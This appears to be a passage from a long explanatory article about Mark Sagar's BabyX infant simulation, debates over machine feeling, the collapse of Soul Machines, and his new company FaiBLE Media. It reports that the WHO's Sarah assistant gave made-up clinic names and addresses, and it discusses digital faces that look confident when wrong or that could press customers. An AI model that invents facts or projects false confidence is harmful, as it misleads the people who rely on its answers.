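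The reaction is good evidence that the animation affected people, but little evidence about whether the brain model was responsible, because nobody compared BabyX with an equally realistic baby running on simple rules. The researchers knew they still had to validate BabyX. They planned to see whether parents behaved as naturally with it as with their own or another child, and suggested that damaging parts of the virtual brain might test the lower-level models.

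Two papers extended the work in 2023. In one, *A platform for holistic embodied models of infant cognition*, Sagar, Moser and colleagues applied BabyX to event processing, which broadly means turning a stream of sights and movements into separate happenings that an infant can remember and anticipate. One co-author was Alistair Knott, an AI researcher with a theory that the order in which people perceive and act underlies the structure of sentences.

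The other paper, *Deconstructing and reconstructing turn-taking in caregiver-infant interactions* (Sagar, Henderson and colleagues, 2023), was about cooperation. The researchers gave BabyX a simple ability to take turns without words. They also observed real infants with their caregivers and found nonverbal turn-taking consistent with the model. This was a proper comparison with human behaviour, but an easy test to pass, because turn-taking is common in games between adults and babies and many different mechanisms could produce it. A harder test would be to predict something less familiar, such as how the timing changes when one partner misses a turn. The people testing the model also had an interest in it. Sagar led Soul Machines, which was developing BabyX by then, and Knott worked for the company under contract from 2016 to 2023, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Ali Knott*.

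Henderson's use for BabyX depended less on the accuracy of its simulated brain. Psychologists can ask a parent to keep a still face briefly and watch how the baby responds, but they can't ask a baby to keep a still face. With BabyX, they can change one feature of the infant's behaviour and measure its effect on the adult. In *Digital infant in world-first psychology research* (2024), the University of Auckland announced that Henderson and Florian Bednarski were looking for 80 caregivers of children aged 12 to 36 months to play puzzles and other games with BabyX. The university described this as BabyX's first use in research.

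A year later, Bednarski, Henderson and Sagar (2025) reported in *Modulating Joint Coordinated Engagement between Caregivers and an AI-Driven Simulation* that caregivers adjusted their behaviour in response to BabyX's signals. Their conference abstract does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect. The result is encouraging for BabyX as a research tool, since it would be useless if adults ignored it. But to learn about parents and babies, researchers also need to know that adults adjust to BabyX as they would to a child.

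A newer simulator takes almost the opposite approach. In *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026) added an adult to MIMo, an existing computer model of an infant with cameras for eyes and about 3,000 touch sensors. They recorded an actor holding and stroking a doll in eight short scenes, then replayed the movements in the simulator to calculate what the infant would see and feel. To check the touch readings, they covered the actor's upper body in wet paint and compared the marks left on the doll with the simulated contacts. Most of the touched areas matched, but the simulator missed contact with the head, partly because it represents the head as a sphere.

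The infant in that simulator is completely passive, and the caregiver repeats a recording. BabyX reacts to a living person, so it is much better for studying a social exchange. But Vaculinova and Hoffmann published their code and could check one of their outputs against a physical measurement, whereas the activity of a virtual amygdala is far harder to check.

### Can BabyX feel anything?

Sagar's work assumes some form of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body that senses, acts and has needs. For example, the eye sees sharply only through a small area of the retina, the fovea, so a baby takes in a scene one item at a time. This affects the order in which information reaches its brain, and BabyX's simulated eyes order information in the same way.

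Emotion has a practical function in this system. In an interview during the Covid pandemic, Sagar told Vikas Shah of Thought Economics that emotion helps coordinate the brain and body. For example, a person who fails to reach a goal may feel sad, and the accompanying chemical changes affect what they do next. He described BabyX as "part science project, part philosophy project, and part art project" and hoped it would advance the discussion of consciousness and sentience.

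Sagar's claims about what he was building have varied. When the Royal Society Te Apārangi, New Zealand's national academy, elected him a Fellow in 2019, he told the University of Auckland that his team was making "an expressive machine that can learn from experience, emote and think for itself". "Emote" means to show emotion, so he left open whether the machine has any.

Sagar was more cautious in an interview with Lee from 2022 or later. He said "nobody really knows" whether a purely computational consciousness is possible, or whether consciousness is a basic property of matter or comes from the way matter is organised. He also said, "I don't believe a digital model will ever understand human suffering", unless it had a human life, which he did not expect. Otherwise, he thought, it could have only an abstract idea of suffering.

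An obvious objection to the idea that BabyX has feelings is that simulating a feeling is different from having one, just as a computer can model a storm without producing rain. Anil Seth (2026), a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, gives this objection some support in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. He thinks consciousness is more likely to belong to life than to computation. BabyX's cortisol is a number that changes other numbers, whereas a baby's cortisol helps keep the body alive, and the baby can die if that system fails.

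The usual reply is that a mind may be more like arithmetic than a storm, and a simulated calculator really does add. If a feeling consists of certain states having the right effects on attention, memory and behaviour, then a sufficiently complete simulation would have the feeling too. BabyX's developers leaned towards this view in 2021. They argued that BabyX had a stronger claim to moral consideration than a commercial digital person that chose its expressions from hand-written rules, even if the two looked equally convincing. BabyX had a changing internal state, goals, learned emotional associations and some ability to attend to its own emotions. They still concluded that it was far simpler than a rat or mouse brain and did not yet have moral status, though a later version might.

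That is the closest thing to a reply from Sagar's side, though it predates Seth's essay. It gives good reasons for looking inside a machine instead of judging it by its face. But it doesn't settle the argument with Seth, because every item on the list is a form of computation, and Seth doubts that computation is enough. Sagar even conceded some of Seth's case when he said that understanding suffering depends on living a human life.

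Seth also worries about machines that only seem conscious. He thinks people can harm themselves psychologically by treating such machines as if they had no feelings. BabyX had already produced a strong sense of that conflict in the SIGGRAPH audience, and its developers worried that someone who mistreated it might behave worse towards real babies. The evidence from violent video games was mixed, so they were cautious. They limited stroking to BabyX's upper arm and allowed only themselves and participants in approved, supervised experiments to use it.

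## Soul Machines, its failure and Sagar's next company

While BabyX was still a research project, the University of Auckland thought it could lead to a commercial product. Businesses could use similar software to give their automated customer service an adult face that customers could talk to on screen. UniServices, the university's commercial arm, helped Sagar start a company with Greg Cross, who had co-founded the wireless charging firm PowerbyProxi. They launched Soul Machines in November 2016 with US$7.5 million from Horizons Ventures of Hong Kong and Iconiq Capital, as Fiona Rotherham reported for BusinessDesk.

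Sources disagree about who ran the company, mainly because the job changed hands and old biographies stayed online. Sagar was the first chief executive, and Cross joined to build the business, according to NZ Manufacturer's *AI deal biggest yet for University of Auckland/UniServices*. A Cesium profile that mentions Sagar's 2019 election to the Royal Society Te Apārangi also calls him chief executive, so he probably kept the job until at least then. By July 2022 he was chief science officer and Cross was chief executive, according to Rotherham (2022) in *Soul Machines laying off staff as US investment tightens*, so profiles from 2026 that still call Sagar chief executive are years out of date. Julie Kim, a former marketing executive at Uber, replaced Cross in September 2023, as Chris Keall reported in *Founders out Greg Cross and Mark Sagar out, new investor in*. A page on the Soul Machines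 website listed Kim as chief executive at the top and Cross as chief executive further down.

### One conversation with a digital person

Soul Machines called its product a "digital person". Suppose a customer on a bank's website asks one aloud how to replace a lost card. The browser sends the sound to a server, along with the webcam picture if the customer allows it. Speech-recognition software, usually from another company, turns the question into text and passes it to a conversation engine such as IBM's Watson or Google's Dialogflow. The engine matches the question to the topic of lost cards and returns the answer the bank wrote for it. A speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud.

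Soul Machines supplied the face and its behaviour. Its software matched the lips to the speech, moved the eyes and head, chose expressions to suit the words and the customer's reactions, and sent the result back as live video. The company called the platform Human OS and the part that controlled behaviour the Digital Brain. The Digital Brain grew out of the BabyX research, but it contained no information about bank cards.

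The conversation engine was usually the weak point. It could recognise a report of a lost card in many wordings, but if the bank had not foreseen a question, the digital person could do little but apologise. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, showed a way round this. A large language model can compose an answer to almost any question, so clients no longer had to write every reply in advance. By mid-2024 Soul Machines was offering the public assistants for learning Spanish, planning trips and doing homework, and several of them used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

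Digital people became much better to talk to, but Soul Machines now depended on OpenAI, which was also a competitor. OpenAI sold its models to anyone, and its own app already let people speak to ChatGPT. In May 2024, it introduced GPT-4o and demonstrated a voice that could laugh and respond to the user's tone. GPT-4o had no face, but it offered some of the emotional responsiveness that Soul Machines had been selling.

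### Nadia, Jamie, Sophie and Sarah

Soul Machines' most ambitious early project was Nadia, which it made for Australia's National Disability Insurance Agency. The agency wanted people with disabilities to be able to ask about their entitlements without struggling through forms and websites, and involved them in the design. The actress Cate Blanchett recorded the voice, and IBM's Watson was to supply the answers.

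The agency presented Nadia in February 2017 but never released it to the public. In September, ABC News reported that the project had stalled. The government had become nervous about new technology after its online census crashed and its "robo-debt" scheme sent people wrong demands for repayment. A wrong answer from Nadia could similarly deprive someone of support they were entitled to. Soul Machines didn't make the part of the system that produced the answers, so a better face would not have reduced that risk.

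Three large companies also gave Soul Machines publicity. ANZ bank introduced a digital assistant called Jamie in 2018, Air New Zealand showed one called Sophie at an event in Los Angeles, and Mercedes-Benz had Sarah. (A radio host complained that all three were women. Cross replied that the company made male ones too and clients chose.)

None of the three lasted. ANZ told Keall that it had stopped offering Jamie to customers in early 2022. Air New Zealand chose Oscar, a simple cartoon chatbot it had developed itself, and by 2024 used no Soul Machines technology. Mercedes-Benz had been an investor and a prospective anchor customer, but by 2024 Soul Machines no longer listed it among its main clients.

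The company found other customers. Its website listed Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Heineken and the World Health Organization (WHO), among others. ANZ, Air New Zealand and Mercedes-Benz had all been on similar lists. These lists don't show how much each client paid or whether it used a digital person for more than a trial.

### The case for giving machines faces

Sagar has long argued that people achieve most by cooperating, and that cooperation between people and intelligent machines will become just as important. Faces make cooperation easier by providing cues that a text box doesn't. If a listener frowns, the speaker can rephrase a sentence before finishing it, and a glance can show which of two objects someone means. UniServices' *Soul Machines* makes a commercial case for faces, arguing that as companies automate customer service, they need some other way to make each customer feel valued.

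Independent evidence for the benefit is fairly weak. In 2007 Nick Yee, Jeremy Bailenson and Kathryn Rickertsen pooled 25 experiments that compared computer interfaces with and without a humanlike face. Adding a face explained only about 2.5% of the variation in results, and it affected how people rated the experience more than how well they did the task. Making the face behave more realistically mattered less than having one at all, which was awkward for Soul Machines because its main advantage was realism. However, the faces in these experiments were far cruder than Sagar's, so the studies may understate what a good one can do.

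A face that makes people cooperate could also make them easier to manipulate. Anna Lo of SoftBank, one of the company's investors, told UniServices that brands wanted AI to create "an intimate, personalised experience with their customers at scale". A good salesperson notices when a customer hesitates and knows when to press. A brand could in principle use a digital person with access to a webcam to do this to thousands of customers at once.

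Users can also trust a digital person when they shouldn't, even if the client means well. People often judge an answer partly by how sure the speaker looks. In a digital person, a language model writes the answer and another program animates the face, so the face can look calm and attentive whether the answer is true or false. The WHO had this problem with Sarah, a health assistant with a Soul Machines face, which it launched in April 2024. MIT Technology Review reported that Sarah had given made-up names and addresses for clinics in San Francisco. The WHO warned users that the answers might be inaccurate.

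Soul Machines' public ethics policy was mostly a statement of good intentions. On its website, the company promised to make AI "accessible and ethical for all" and quoted Cross as saying that the future of AI did not lie in "manipulating reality". The page set no limits on how clients could use a customer's facial expressions and did not specify when a digital person should admit uncertainty.

Sagar's answer was that an emotionally responsive machine should help people work with it, though he conceded to Lee that it would not really understand their suffering. That is a sensible limit on what such a machine should pretend to be, but a client could still exploit the pretence. A better safeguard might be to generate expressions from the state of the program, as BabyX did, so that an observer can learn something true about the program by watching its face. A digital person could look doubtful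 when its language model was likely to be wrong, although this would need a reliable estimate of the model's confidence, and language models are often confidently wrong.

### From US$70 million to receivership

After its first US$7.5 million, Soul Machines raised US$7 million in 2018 in a round led by Mercedes-Benz, US$40 million in early 2020 and US$70 million in early 2022. UniServices dates the last round to February 2023, apparently a year late. The four rounds add up to US$124.5 million, but Keall and UniServices both put the total at more than US$135 million. The difference probably came from smaller investments that the company did not announce as separate rounds. Noteworthy's *Greg Cross* gives about NZ$225 million, roughly the same amount in New Zealand dollars.

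The company had more than 100 employees at its height. In July 2022, months after the US$70 million round, it was preparing to lay some of them off and blamed a shortage of American investment. Cross later acknowledged layoffs in 2022 and 2023 but gave no numbers. Keall reported another round of departures around the second quarter of 2024.

Both founders resigned from the board in June 2024, and Sagar stepped down as chief scientific officer at about the same time. Cross had stopped being chief executive in September 2023, which Noteworthy gives as the date he left. Neither man gave a public reason for leaving. Keall, drawing on a shareholder list released on 22 July 2024, reported that the two remaining directors both worked for private equity firms with minority stakes.

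Much of the company's ownership had also changed. On 1 July 2024 it issued 110 million new shares, about twice the number that already existed, and an investor called Bartok became the largest shareholder. Shareholders who bought none of the new shares would have kept only about a third of their previous percentage. Mercedes-Benz's stake, for example, fell from 4.4% to 1.6% in a year.

Tim Warren, founder of the chatbot firm Ambit, told Keall it was unclear whether Soul Machines had raised money at a higher valuation, a lower one or as a rescue. The number of new shares makes a high valuation very unlikely. If investors paid cash for all of them, they would have had to invest twice what the existing company was worth. For a company that had already raised more than US$135 million, that makes sense only if the share price had fallen a long way.

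Soul Machines lasted another year and a half. On 5 February 2026 Leon Bowker and Luke Norman of the accounting firm KPMG became its receivers and began looking for buyers, according to the journalist Tim Hunter (2026), in *Soul Machines in receivership*. A receiver takes control of a company's assets, usually for a lender with a claim on them, and sells them to try to recover the debt. Noteworthy calls the receivership voluntary, which suggests the directors asked for it.

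Soul Machines owed creditors more than NZ$19.5 million, according to the receivers' first report, which NBR covered in *Soul Machines owes $19.5m in receivership* (2026). Shareholders probably lost much more, because they had invested more than ten times that amount and are paid only after all creditors have been repaid. The company had claimed 27 patent families, which were an obvious asset to sell, but no sale appears to have been reported.

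### Why it failed

The most common explanation for Soul Machines' failure is that ChatGPT and its competitors made digital people look expensive. Mark Clare of the investment bank Clare Capital told Keall that large technology companies were turning other firms' specialist products into commodities, though he said he did not know Soul Machines' finances. Cross told Forbes Australia in April 2024 that the popularity of chatbots had made it a "challenging time" for companies like his.

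The prices support this. In 2024 Soul Machines charged US$12.99 a month for 40 minutes of conversation, or about 32 cents a minute. The largest plan cost US$2,700 for 10,000 minutes, or 27 cents a minute. A ten-minute call would therefore have cost about US$3, far less than the US$25 to US$33 that Sagar had quoted for a human call when he was at LifeFX. But by 2024 the alternative was often other software rather than a person. ChatGPT offered free spoken conversation, and a business could add a text chatbot to its website for very little.

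Cheap rivals cannot fully explain Soul Machines' failure, because some of its trouble began before they appeared. ANZ dropped Jamie about nine months before ChatGPT's release, and the agency behind Nadia had lost its nerve in 2017. Warren thought Soul Machines had never won enough large customers to justify its valuation, and that many businesses just wanted something cheap. He ran a chatbot company, so he had an interest in this view, but Air New Zealand's choice of a cartoon over Sophie supports it.

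Capital was also scarce in 2022, which hurt many technology companies. But Clare pointed out that investors were still willing to fund companies with growing recurring revenue and a plausible route to profit. If Soul Machines could not raise enough, weak sales were probably part of the reason. Without its revenue figures, outsiders cannot say exactly how much each problem contributed. The order of events suggests that demand was already too low to cover the company's costs, and that ChatGPT then removed its best chance of catching up.

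### FaiBLE Media

Sagar kept working on BabyX with Annette Henderson after he left Soul Machines, and their study of caregivers came out in 2025. SIGGRAPH Asia's 2023 biography, *Mark Sagar*, lists him as director of the Laboratory for Animate Technologies, but it is unclear whether he still holds that post. His main public role is now chief AI officer of FaiBLE Media, where Sharad Devarajan is chief executive, according to TelecomLive's *Silicon Valley-based FaiBLE Media launches with focus on AI storytelling in India*. Devarajan founded the comics and animation company Graphic India, which incubated FaiBLE. He and Sagar unveiled FaiBLE in Singapore on 16 January 2026.

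FaiBLE wants to find out why some stories move people and others don't. It calls this research "The AlphaFold of Storytelling", after the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold's developers could train it on a large collection of protein structures that scientists had already measured, and test its predictions against new measurements. The comparison is ambitious because there is no similar measurement of what a story means to someone. Ticket sales and audience ratings are available, but they also depend on advertising, famous actors and the weather.

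The company's first format is called "Quantum Stories". The audience explores a story world through different characters, timelines and points of view, while AI keeps the events consistent. Sagar told AnimationXpress that no team of human writers could do this for a vast number of individual storylines. The number of storylines does grow quickly. A story with 20 choices between two options has more than a million possible paths, which is why writers of interactive fiction usually make the branches rejoin.

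Keeping the story consistent is difficult because Sagar wants the canon, the set of events that officially happened in the story, to keep growing as people explore. If one viewer saves a character and another lets her die, the software has to keep the two versions apart or decide which one counts. FaiBLE has not publicly explained how it would do this, or how much control the original author would have.

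FaiBLE's first planned film is an adaptation of "The Gentle Seduction", a 1989 short story by Marc Stiegler. A woman living near Mount Rainier is wary of new technology but gradually accepts it, from nanotechnology to brain implants, and finds that she is still herself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has cited the story as an influence. FaiBLE has secured the exclusive film rights and begun early-stage production, according to AnimationXpress' *AI-driven company FaiBLE brings first feature film ‘The Gentle Seduction’*. Columbia Business School noted in *AI Tech to Power Faible’s Film Adaptation of Silicon Valley Sci-Fi Tale* (2026) that Variety covered the project in March 2026.

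FaiBLE plans to release the film in six languages at once using what it calls a "trans-creation engine". The software is supposed to change the characters, settings and performances as well as the voices, so that each version seems to come from the country where it is showing. One director would remain in charge of all the versions. Sagar adapted a performance on a smaller scale when he matched Andy Serkis's mouth shapes to King Kong's. For this film, someone would have to decide what should replace Mount Rainier in an Indian version, and whether a woman in India would resist the same technologies for the same reasons.

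FaiBLE was still assembling its team in January 2026, and it does not appear to have released a Quantum Story, a scene from the film or a technical account of either system.
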